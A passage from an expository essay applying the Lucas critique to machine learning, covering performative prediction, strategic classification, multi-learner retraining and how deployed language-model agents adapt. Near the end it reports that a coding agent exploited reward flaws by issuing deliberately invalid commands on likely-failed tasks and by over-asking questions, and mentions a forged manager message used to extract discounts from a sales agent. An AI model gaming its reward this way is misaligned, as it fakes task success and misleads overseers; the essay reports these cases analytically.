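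| Type of model | Spending rule: trained on one rule | Spending rule: trained on many | Interest rate rule: trained on one rule | Interest rate rule: trained on many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Simple neural network | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| LSTM (a network with memory) | 2.78 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Transformer | 2.91 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

In the first economy, the new rule made government spending higher and more persistent. Flexibility increased the error there, with the transformer's about four times the linear model's. In the second, the central bank doubled its response to inflation, and all the errors were modest. Xu argues that higher government spending moves the economy into conditions that the training data do not cover, whereas a stricter central bank keeps it within a narrower range of familiar conditions. The scaling probably contributes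 too. Errors are measured in units of the movements under the old rule, and inflation moves less under the stricter rule, which limits how wrong a prediction can be. In three further economies, with new rules for unemployment benefits, carbon taxes and the cost of starting a firm, networks trained on one rule had errors ranging from 3.3 to 18.9.

Training on many rules greatly reduced the larger errors. But the test rule fell within the range of the training rules, so the networks did not have to extrapolate. Xu acknowledges this and has not yet tested them on a rule outside the range. No country's history contains hundreds of policy regimes, so the extra data have to come from a structural model solved again under each rule. A network trained this way will reproduce that model's answers, including its mistakes. If the data had come from the representative-household model in Chang and colleagues'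 study, the network would have learned a labor supply elasticity that does not change when taxes do.

### Simulated people

*Economists are becoming scaling-pilled* argues for another approach, simulating the people themselves with language models. People form expectations by reading the news and talking to one another, so a model that uses only past inflation figures can't detect a change until it appears in those figures. A language model can read the announcement of a new policy and reason about how people will respond. Early in 2020, for example, it might have inferred from reports of a new virus that lockdowns would disrupt supply, governments would spend heavily, and inflation could follow.

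This addresses a weakness of fitted relations, since Lucas's households also changed their spending as soon as they heard the announcement. But it is easy to produce plausible reasoning about inflation after the event. A language model may also have been trained on accounts of how past reforms turned out, so if it correctly predicts the end of the Austrian hyperinflation, it may only be reproducing those accounts. A fair test therefore has to use rules that nobody has faced before.

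Manning and Horton (2026) model the decision-makers in *General Social Agents*, although they do not present the work as a test of Lucas's argument. They started with a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for one less than the other also gets a bonus. Someone who gives it no thought asks for 20, someone who expects this asks for 19, and so on. Manning and Horton instructed copies of the language model GPT-4o to reason to different depths, then chose the mixture of copies that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices.

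They also tried instructions with no theory behind them, such as personality types or orders to pick particular numbers. Some of these matched the human choices in one version of the game just as well but failed in other versions. As with the two groups of farmers, good fit under one set of rules was not enough to distinguish the useful instructions from the useless ones.

Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 of them at random, and had 4,500 people play. To predict the players' choices, they used the mixture of simulated people they had chosen months earlier. In the average game, the mixture gave the choices people actually made 1.54 times as much probability as the language model did without special instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the other's. Calculating the equilibrium of each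 new game is a small-scale version of the economists' remedy, because it starts from what people want, which here is money, and works out their decisions again under the new rules.

However, they did better at predicting how people play a game for the first time. Lucas was concerned with what people do once they have understood a policy and adjusted to it, and players who repeat a game often move away from their first choices. A mixture that predicts beginners well might then predict experienced players worse than the equilibrium does. Manning and Horton's guarantee of accuracy covers only the family of games they sampled from, and a permanent change in income tax, with years of wages at stake, is well outside that family. So there is good evidence that language models can predict people's first reactions to unfamiliar rules, but not yet that they can predict behavior after people have adjusted.

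#### Agents that learn the rule as an input

A different kind of simulation lets artificial households learn by trial and error. Economists have long used *agent-based models*, which simulate many individuals and add up the results, but the individuals usually follow rules the modeler wrote in advance. Those rules are as vulnerable to a policy change as any fitted equation. Households that learn their own rules under one tax system also have to be retrained whenever taxes change.

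*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the retraining by letting households observe the policy. In its tax example, each household sees its own wealth, income and productivity, the general wage, and the current tax rates, then chooses how much to work and save. Consumption raises its welfare and long hours lower it. A simulated government adjusts the tax rates to raise the households' total welfare, and both sides keep learning. Because households face many tax rates during training, they learn a single decision rule that covers all of them. A statistician with data from one regime cannot see this complete rule. The government's policy is also a choice within the model, which partly answers Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon's objection.

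The simulated government achieved higher welfare than a market without taxes. Households worked and saved less, consumed more and earned higher wages, and wealth became more equal. The method can therefore find good policies for the simulated households, but its predictions about real ones depend on the formula that Evans and colleagues chose for how people value consumption and leisure. If real families care about something else, such as keeping up with their neighbors, the simulated ones will adapt to a new tax in the wrong way, however well they have learned. Simulated households that rarely faced a 70 percent tax in training have also had little chance to learn how to respond to one.

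## When releasing a system changes the population it was measured on

In the examples so far, households, firms and traders have adapted to a regime set by a government's policy rule. A company that tests a trading bot, a negotiating program or a credit-scoring model before releasing it faces a similar problem, because people and other programs may adapt to the system once they start interacting with it. The released system is then part of the regime for them.

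Let $a$ be the agent under test and $p$ the test population, meaning the other agents it meets and their proportions. If agents with decision rule $s_j$ make up a share $w_j$ of that population, and $a$ scores $u(a,s_j)$ against them on average, the test result is

$$U(a,p) = \sum_j w_j\,u(a,s_j)$$

The test holds $p$ fixed. After release, the population becomes $P(a)$, which depends on the agent the company released. With $w'_j$ and $s'_j$ for the new shares and decision rules, the test result is wrong by

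$$U(a,P(a)) - U(a,p) = \sum_j (w'_j - w_j)\,u(a,s_j) + \sum_j w'_j\,[\,u(a,s'_j) - u(a,s_j)\,]$$

The first sum is the effect of a *composition shift*, in which the proportions change but every agent keeps its decision rule. The second is the effect of a *response shift*, in which other agents change their rules because of $a$. (If some of them change for unrelated reasons, that part of the second sum is ordinary drift.)

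A tester who recorded a separate score against each type can correct for a composition shift by reweighting the scores, as long as the test included every type. To correct for a response shift, the tester needs scores against the decision rules in use after release, which may not have existed during the test.

### An example with two rankings

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose each match lasts ten rounds. Half of the test population always cooperates, and the other half plays *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

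An agent that always defects scores 50 against a cooperator. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, so its average is 32. Tit-for-tat scores 30 against both types, because neither defects first. The test therefore ranks always-defect above tit-for-tat.

Once a company releases always-defect, the owners of the cooperators have a reason to switch to tit-for-tat. A cooperator earns nothing against always-defect, whereas tit-for-tat earns 9, and the two do equally well against everyone else. If all these owners switch, always-defect's score falls to 14, while tit-for-tat still scores 30. When a share $q$ of the population cooperates, always-defect scores $14 + 36q$, so it falls behind tit-for-tat once more than one in nine of the original cooperators has switched.

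A popular agent also meets copies of itself, which is a composition shift. Two always-defect agents earn 10 points each, and tit-for-tat earns 9 against one of them. The table adds this effect:

| Population | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Test population | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| Cooperators' owners switch to tit-for-tat | 14.0 | 30.0 |
| Copies of always-defect make up 20%, nobody switches | 27.6 | 25.8 |
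| Copies make up 20%, and cooperators' owners switch | 13.2 | 25.8 |

In the last row, the composition shift lowers always-defect's test score by 4.4 points, and the response shift lowers it by another 14.4. Only the response shift reverses the ranking. If the company had released tit-for-tat instead, the cooperators' owners would have had no reason to respond, and tit-for-tat's score would have stayed at 30.

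Owners have more incentive to switch when the new agent is more common. If always-defect makes up 1 percent of the population, an owner who switches gains only 0.09 points per match on average, and many won't bother. At 20 percent, the gain is 1.8 points on top of an average of 24. A small trial may therefore show no response even though a full release would cause a large one.

The adjustment may not stop at tit-for-tat either. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth scores 32 against tit-for-tat, 2 points more than another tit-for-tat would. If owners know how long a match lasts, some will adopt this rule, and others will adjust in response. To predict what a released system will eventually score, a tester needs to know whether and where these adjustments settle.

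### When people know the rule

Machine-learning researchers have studied this question mainly for models that make predictions about people. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that students do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to decide whom to admit, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

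In Hardt and colleagues' model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. A player called Contestant then alters the features that the rule uses if acceptance is worth more than the alteration costs. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it needs a rule that still works after Contestant responds.

Suppose the school wants the children whose homes already contain at least 100 books, a book costs 4 dollars, and admission is worth 201 dollars to every family. A family will then buy up to 50 books to qualify. If the school sets the cutoff at 100, it admits everyone who started with 50 or more. If it sets the cutoff at 150, only families that started with at least 100 books buy enough to qualify, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. However, a family that started with 100 books has to spend 200 dollars on 50 more, even though its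 child already met the school's real criterion.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn nearly optimal rules when the cost of changing features is the price of the new ones minus the value of the old ones, as with books. They also proved that for costs in general, no efficient method can always come close to the best rule unless P = NP.

The school is applying the economists' remedy by predicting what families will do from what they want and what it costs them. The remedy again depends on getting both right. If families can buy used books for 2 dollars, they will buy up to 100, and the cutoff of 150 will admit everyone who started with 50 or more. Hardt and colleagues used data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, to test how much such errors matter. Their method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were only roughly right and there was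 little gaming. But they modelled the spammers' reactions, so the test cannot show how real spammers would have responded.

### Retraining on people who react

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general theory that does not require anyone to know these costs. It also covers predictions that change the outcome itself. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

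The theory summarizes the whole reaction in a *distribution map* $D(\theta)$, which gives the data that people will generate if the developer releases model $\theta$. (In Lucas's equations, $\theta$ described how people behave. Here it stands for the released model.) If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss, or error, on a data point $z$, its *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that its own release produces:

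$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

This corresponds to $U(a,P(a))$, except that lower is better. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. Developers usually cannot search for it directly, because they see $D(\theta)$ only after releasing $\theta$. Instead, they commonly retrain. They release a model, collect new data, fit a new model to the data and release that. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

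Economists had asked long before whether a forecast can still come true once it is published. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it could not, since an influential forecast changes the activity it is about. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. For example, if forecasting 0 percent of the vote for a candidate leads to a result above 0, and forecasting 100 percent leads to a result below 100, then some forecast in between must equal the result it produces.

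Retraining may or may not lead a developer to that forecast. Suppose an app predicts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the predicted time is long. If the app predicts $\theta$ minutes, the trip takes $45 - 0.5\theta$ minutes. A prediction of 30 is stable because it comes true. If the app first predicts 20, the trip takes 35 minutes, so the retrained app predicts 35. Further retraining gives 27.5, 31.25 and 29.4, and the distance from 30 halves each time.

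If drivers react three times as strongly, the trip takes $75 - 1.5\theta$ minutes. A prediction of 30 is still stable, but an app that first predicts 28 will next predict 33, then 25.5, 36.75 and 19.9. Each retraining fits the latest data perfectly but moves the prediction further from 30.

#### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which retraining converges, for models with any number of parameters. It depends on how strongly people react and on the shape of the loss:

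- $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model moves by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that points have to travel to turn one set into the other.
- $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.
- $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the model varies. When $\gamma$ is large, the loss is a steep bowl with a clear lowest point.

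If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model $\theta_S$, and after $k$ rounds of retraining

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_S\| \leq \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_S\|$$

If two models are a distance $d$ apart, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. If those losses have curvature of at least $\gamma$, a slope difference of that size separates their minimums by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Retraining moves each model to the minimum of its own loss, so the two end up closer together whenever $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1. Repeated retraining draws all starting models toward a single one.

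In the road example, squared error makes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ equal, so the threshold for $\varepsilon$ is 1, between the weak reaction of 0.5 and the strong reaction of 1.5. Above the threshold, a developer may still succeed by retraining more cautiously. With the strong reaction, if the app moves only halfway toward the new data each time, it goes from 28 to 30.5, then 29.9 and 30.03.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores 18,357 borrowers, who could alter three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. The borrowers' features came from a real dataset but their reactions came from a formula, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure how large $\varepsilon$ is for a real bank.

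The theorem assumes that the distribution map is fixed, so the same model always produces the same data, just as Lucas's function $\theta(\lambda)$ is assumed to stay the same while $\lambda$ changes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, relax this assumption by letting a share $\alpha$ of the data come from outside sources that the model cannot influence but that may drift. This raises the threshold to $\gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$. For example, if half of the road data come from drivers who never look at the app, the effective reaction falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and ordinary retraining works again. But the stable prediction now moves whenever the outside data do. Lee and Zrnic show that the loss from lagging behind it grows in proportion to the total distance it moves, so retraining works much better under slow drift than under sudden changes.

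#### When no single model is stable

People's circumstances sometimes change abruptly at a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is low. Suppose the cutoff is 50 percent and a student will graduate only with help. If the model predicts 50 percent or less, the student gets help and graduates, so the retrained model predicts 100 percent for the next such student. That student gets no help and drops out, and after retraining the prediction falls to 0. Retraining alternates between these two predictions forever, and no prediction in between is stable.

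Even when a stable model exists, it may be very hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that just above the convergence threshold, the problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, so it probably has no efficient solution. This holds even for squared error and reactions as simple as the drivers', but only when the model has many parameters. With one parameter, a developer who knows how drivers react can find the stable prediction by solving one equation.

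Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the developer use a mixture of models. In the school example, suppose the developer retrains on all past data, not just the latest outcome. Starting from 100 percent, the predictions go to 50, 67, 50 and 60 percent, and approach the cutoff. Choosing at random among all the models released gives a mixture that is almost stable. Farina and Perdomo proved that this works for any *no-regret* method, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The result requires no assumption about how people react.

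The guarantee is limited because it compares models in hindsight on the data that the released models produced. No other model would have done better on that data, but another model might have done much better if the developer had released it, because people would then have behaved differently. The old econometric simulations made the same comparison when they held behavior fixed and varied the policy.

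### Why a stable model can be a poor one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, an example that can also describe a video platform. Suppose that without the platform's influence, viewers would watch 60 percent of the suggested videos of one kind and 40 percent of another. The platform promotes videos it expects people to watch, so for each percentage point its prediction is above or below 50 percent, the actual rate rises or falls by 0.3 points. Retraining settles at predictions of 64.3 and 35.7 percent, which match the actual rates.

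Yet predicting 75 and 25 percent gives a lower average squared error. The actual rates are then 67.5 and 32.5 percent, so the predictions are wrong, but viewing has become more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects. If the current model is $\varphi$ and $R(\theta, D)$ is the average loss of $\theta$ on data $D$, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = R(\theta, D(\varphi)) + [\,R(\theta, D(\theta)) - R(\theta, D(\varphi))\,]$$

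A test on current data measures the first term, and the bracket is the effect of the release. While the stable model is in use, its error on current data is 0.230 and the more extreme model's is 0.241. After the more extreme model is released, its error falls to 0.225. The test therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

A lower error is not necessarily good for viewers, who now get a narrower choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error *steering*, as opposed to learning. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they affect people, but often undesirable. A bank that charged all its borrowers ruinous interest could correctly predict that they would all default.

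Retraining can even lead to the worst available model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an abstract example that can be applied to a bus company. Suppose the company runs a fraction $\theta$ of its full timetable and earns $\theta z - \theta^2/2$, where $z$ measures how many passengers each bus attracts. Passengers give up on infrequent buses, so $z$ is $0.8\theta$. At the full timetable, the company earns 0.30. But if it treats the current $z$ of 0.8 as fixed, it will calculate that running 80 percent of the buses earns more. It makes the cut, passengers leave, and its earnings fall to 0.19. Using the new data, it then cuts to 64 percent, which earns 0.12, and it keeps cutting with each retraining. The convergence theorem applies here, since the reaction of 0.8 is below the threshold of 1, but it only guarantees that the company will approach the stable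 point, which in this case is running no buses and earning nothing.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly enough. The distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. For the bus company, this bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because $\theta$ can only range from 0 to 1.

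Anagnostides and colleagues point out that, in game theory, a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium and an optimal model to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player moves first and anticipates the response. This difference also matters for agents. If everyone in a population always defects, always-defect is the best response, earning 10 points to tit-for-tat's 9, and further tests in that population will keep confirming this. But if a company released tit-for-tat so widely that other agents mostly met it, their best response would be to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and tit-for-tat would earn 27.

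To find an optimal model, a developer has to learn about the distribution map. One approach is to release slightly different models and observe how the data change. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the map first and then choosing the best model under that estimate, which needs fewer observations if the assumed form of the map is right. Both approaches involve experimenting on real people, so the number of releases matters as well as the amount of data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) examines how few releases are enough to reach stability, though not optimality.

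Observing existing users can also mislead. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a sample that reacts differently from the wider population to the same predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample fulfill the predictions while everyone else does the opposite. For example, the first users of the travel app might follow its suggestions out of loyalty, while later users learn to avoid the roads it recommends.

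### Several learners at once

The theory so far covers one developer who retrains while everyone else reacts by a fixed rule. In many markets, several developers retrain at the same time. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) lets each developer's data depend on all the released models. Its examples include navigation apps that share the same roads, universities that compete for applicants, and ride-hailing platforms whose customers compare prices.

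Narang and colleagues proved that joint retraining converges if

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i\beta_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2} < 1$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ measures how far learner $i$'s data move when the models change together. Farina and Perdomo note that this becomes harder to satisfy as the number of learners $n$ grows.

Suppose that several identical navigation apps predict the travel time on one road, and that each extra minute in any app's prediction shortens the trip by 0.4 minutes. Each retraining reduces the error to 40 percent of its previous size with one app, and to 80 percent with two. With three, the error grows by 20 percent each time, so an initial error of 2 minutes becomes 2.4, then 2.9 and 3.5. A developer who tested the app alone on this road would have found that retraining quickly reduced its error, but that result would no longer hold once two rivals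 released the same app.

When a learner changes its model, it affects its loss directly and also indirectly, by changing the data. Joint retraining accounts only for the direct effect, even when it converges. For instance, a ride-hailing platform that retrains on current demand leaves out the customers who would go to a rival if it raised its prices. At a Nash equilibrium of the full game, each platform would take those customers into account. Narang and colleagues show that finding such an equilibrium requires stricter conditions than finding a stable point.

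Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied learners that all predict the same outcome and adjust their models step by step, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. If the steps are small enough, the learners converge to a stable point that, in this setting, is also optimal. But for any fixed step size, their behavior can become chaotic once their combined influence on the outcome is large enough. Two markets that start out almost identical can then follow completely different paths, so even a very accurate measurement of today's market is little help in predicting its later behavior.

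Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures extends to this case. If every learner uses a no-regret method, the combined record of their models is approximately stable, however many learners there are and however strongly they influence the data. But the guarantee covers only the average over all rounds. The models in use on a given day may still be changing, so a newcomer tested against them could face different ones a week later.

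## How deployed AI agents adapt, and where the analogy is weak

Time in the theory of retraining passes in rounds. For deployed AI agents, a round can last seconds or months, depending on what changes. Most of these agents are language models that can act, for example by sending offers or editing files. Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers inside its network, which usually don't change after release. The model then responds to its *context*, all the text it receives, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes saved from earlier conversations. The agents that a tested agent meets can change because their context changes, a developer changes their weights, or somebody replaces them with different agents.

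### From seconds to months

The fastest changes happen inside a single conversation. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had copies of four small language models play ten-round games in pairs. In one game, action A earns 5 or 3 points, depending on what the other player does, and action B earns only 1 or 0, so neither player has a reason to choose B. Yet in 591 of the 600 pairs that used Qwen 2.5 7B and could not communicate, both players switched actions every round. Most of these pairs switched in step, so both players earned 5 points in one round and nothing in the next. A player who chose at random, ignoring earlier rounds, would switch at most half the time on average. The alternation therefore almost certainly came from the record of past moves in each model's context.

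Lorè and colleagues then let each player send one sentence before every round. The messages were not binding and did not change the payoffs, but the average rate of switching across all the models and games fell from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. Today's leading agents run on much stronger models and may not alternate like this. But any language model that reads the conversation before it acts can respond to a counterpart's last sentence, so messages can change its behavior within seconds.

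An agent's behavior can also change more slowly, through notes it carries from one task to the next. *NLPG* (2026) describes a method in which an agent works through a batch of tasks with a fixed list of written instructions. The software then traces each failure back through the steps that may have caused it and revises the instructions for the next batch. Because the model's weights stay the same, a tester who checked only which model the agent was running on would find no change, even though the agent's behavior could differ after every batch.

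Retraining can also be quick. Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of the programmers who use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects these reactions, adjusts the weights, checks the new version on a fixed set of tests and releases it, as often as every five hours. At that pace, an agent tested alongside Composer for a month could encounter up to 144 versions of it. Cursor also has a model that suggests code as programmers type, and reports needing only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of it and collect the data for the next.

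Retraining adapts a model to its reward, including any mistakes in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Training then favored deliberately invalid commands on tasks that Composer was likely to fail, because discarded examples didn't count against it. Later, the reward penalized bad edits but not questions, so Composer increasingly asked for clarification instead of editing, until Cursor noticed and corrected the reward.

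An agent's owner can change its behavior in minutes by editing its instructions. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) examined agents that decide whether to intervene in discussions on public forums. The same product could respond very differently to the same posts, depending on the model version, the company serving it and the policy written into its instructions. Under one such policy, the small model Llama 3.1 8B intervened every time. (The policy came from data on a different model, which may be part of the reason.)

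Large developers use the same method. Anthropic publishes a *system card* with each Claude model, a report on how the model behaved in tests. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's own app, which supplies safety instructions, than when outside software called it without them. After testers found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse at discussing suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by rewriting the app's instructions.

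The slowest channel is users moving from one agent to another. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The most popular model usually kept its lead for only a few months. The ten leading models of December 2025 had held 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. An individual model can gain users much faster. Fradkin's earlier study, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that a new model's use rises quickly and levels off within weeks.

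A tester can correct for this composition shift only if the test included the agents that users move to. A test population built from the leading models of early 2025 would have contained none of the models that led in December. The market data don't show why users moved. Users may have wanted lower prices or better code, so the models that gain users aren't necessarily the ones that do best against the tested agent.

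### A game in which history should not matter

*When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a group's past affects its behavior when in theory it should have no effect. Fifty agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 each decided whether to join an activity at a price $p$. Each agent had a private value $v$ for joining, from 0 to 49, and gained $b$ more for every participant, so it should join if $v + bn$ is at least $p$, where $n$ is the number of participants.

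At a price of 27.49 and with $b$ at 0.25, the answer is 30 participants. The agent with a value of 20 then gets 20 + 7.5 = 27.5, just above the price, and the agent with a value of 19 falls short. In general, apart from rounding,

$$n = \frac{50-p}{1-b}$$

Economists call this a *fulfilled expectation equilibrium*, because the number of participants everyone expects equals the number who join. The formula contains only the current price and the payoffs, so a group that calculates it does not need the results of earlier rounds.

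Liu and colleagues asked each agent how many participants it expected. Without any history, the agents expected too few at low prices and too many at high ones. The typical error (the root mean square) was 6.7 participants when $b$ was 0.25 and 14.0 when it was 0.75. The agents then played through a sequence of six prices, with a short or long memory of earlier rounds. The table gives their errors:

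| Order of prices | $b$ = 0.25, short memory | $b$ = 0.25, long memory | $b$ = 0.75, short memory | $b$ = 0.75, long memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising steadily | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling steadily | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Up and down, in shrinking swings | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Up and down, in growing swings | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

(The short memory covers one round. Liu and colleagues give the long one as six rounds in one place and thirteen in another.)

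The errors varied widely between rows, even though the model, the payoffs and the set of equilibrium participation levels were the same in all of them. An agent that always guessed 25 participants would have an error of 17.1. With a short memory and swinging prices, the GPT-5 agents did about as badly, and at $b$ = 0.25 they did much worse than agents with no history. A tester who had measured these agents only in single rounds would have badly misjudged what they would expect during a volatile market.

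Liu and colleagues conclude that strong network effects make it harder for agents to coordinate, but part of the difference between strong and weak effects comes from the formula itself. A one-point change in price moves participation by 1.3 agents when $b$ is 0.25 and by 4 when it is 0.75. If agents misjudged the price by the same amount in both cases, their error in participants would be three times as large when $b$ is 0.75.

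History is irrelevant in theory only because the theory assumes that every agent works out the equilibrium and trusts the others to do the same. A person who doubted that the other 49 could work it out would also want to know how many joined last time. The experiment shows that payoffs alone were not enough to predict what these agents expected. No people played the game, so it cannot show that language models rely on history more than people do.

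### Are frozen weights structural?

A frozen model keeps the same weights when its opponents change, just as the households in Lucas's argument keep the same tastes when policy changes. The model fits the argument better in one respect, because a developer can verify that its weights are fixed, while economists have to assume that tastes are. A change that reaches the model only through its context does not alter the weights.

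To see how behavior can shift anyway, let $f_W(c)$ be the average action of a model with weights $W$ in context $c$, and let $q(c)$ be how often that context occurs. The model's average behavior is then

$$\sum_c q(c)\,f_W(c)$$

A new regime changes $q$ but not $f_W$. Suppose a shop's sales agent gives customers a 5-dollar discount, or 20 dollars if they mention a better offer elsewhere. If 10 percent of customers mention one during testing, the average discount is 6.50 dollars. After release, customers learn that mentioning a better offer gets them a larger discount. Once 80 percent do so, the average rises to 17 dollars, even though the shop has not retrained the agent or edited its instructions.

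Given the new proportions, the tester could have predicted the 17 dollars because both kinds of customer appeared in the test. But suppose customers discover a third approach, such as pasting in a forged message from the shop's manager. The weights already determine how the agent will respond, but the tester can't learn that response from the test. A second agent could have given the same discounts throughout the test and still respond to the forgery in the opposite way, just as the forward-looking and cash-strapped farmers planted identically until the subsidy rule changed. Knowing that $f_W$ is fixed therefore helps the tester predict the agent's behavior only for the kinds of input that somebody has sampled.

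This also affects what counts as a response shift. If a decision rule takes the whole context as its input, a frozen model with fixed instructions never changes its rule. Its test score then already includes its reactions to an opponent's moves, provided the test conversations resemble the later ones. A test of ten-round matches measures those reactions over ten rounds, but it cannot measure how the model reacts in round 300.

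A tester with access to a frozen model can give a copy of it an invented history and observe what it does, whereas an economist can't put a sample of households through hyperinflation to see how they respond. Choosing which histories to invent is difficult, because the ones that matter depend on what other agents will discover.

*The AI Economist* (2021) argues that its simulated workers largely escape the critique because they keep learning as a simulated government changes their taxes. That defense does not cover a frozen model, which cannot update its weights when the regime changes. Horton argued in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) that language models are less exposed to the critique because they can reason about a changed environment. This is plausible when the context describes the change, such as a newly announced tax, but reasoning is less help when opponents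 change their behavior without announcing it. In either case, the reasoning comes from the same fixed weights, and its quality in the new situation still needs testing.

A frozen model's mapping from context to action is also not completely fixed. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same context can lead to different actions. Some variation remains even with this randomness turned off. In that setting, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measured a dissimilarity between repeated runs of the same tasks of 32 percent for Qwen3-235B and 9 to 14 percent for three other models.

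Other software can also come between the weights and the user. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that these safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. An earlier version, Fable 5, sometimes passed requests to an older model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in one independent evaluation. Anthropic revised some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch (Anthropic, 2026), which changed how the product behaved without requiring a change to the weights.

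### Where households are a poor guide

Lucas could predict without data that profit-seeking firms would delay purchases if they expected a tax credit next year. A purchasing agent built on a language model might also wait. But it might instead buy at once because it was trained on many advertisements that urge people to use tax credits, or it might ignore the credit.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes AI agents as optimizers whose objectives nobody can be sure of. Some experiments have found that language models choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, the standard economic account of rational choice, but others have cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences at all. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed studies of older models and found that how rationally they behaved varied with the context. If so,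 preferences a tester infers from one set of conversations may not predict choices in another.

The alternating players are an extreme case. No assumption about sensible preferences would have led an economist to expect them to choose B, or to expect messages that didn't affect payoffs to largely stop the alternation. Without assumptions about preferences that predict behavior, a tester cannot calculate what will replace a measured relation when it stops holding.

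Retraining partly restores that way of predicting behavior, because the reward then plays the role of a preference. Someone who knew that Composer's reward penalized bad edits but not questions could have predicted, without knowing anything about its weights, that Composer would ask more questions. But outsiders rarely know the reward used to train a rival's agent.

In simulations, it is also hard to tell whether a language model changed its action because its forecast changed. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two separate functions, one that updates its beliefs and another that turns beliefs and circumstances into actions. An economist can model these separately, for example by changing a household's forecast while holding its tastes fixed, but in a language model one network does both jobs. The paper also finds that simulated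 economies whose agents revise their own strategies remain rare, so most simulated populations leave out some of the ways real ones change.

#### Small changes and automatic learners

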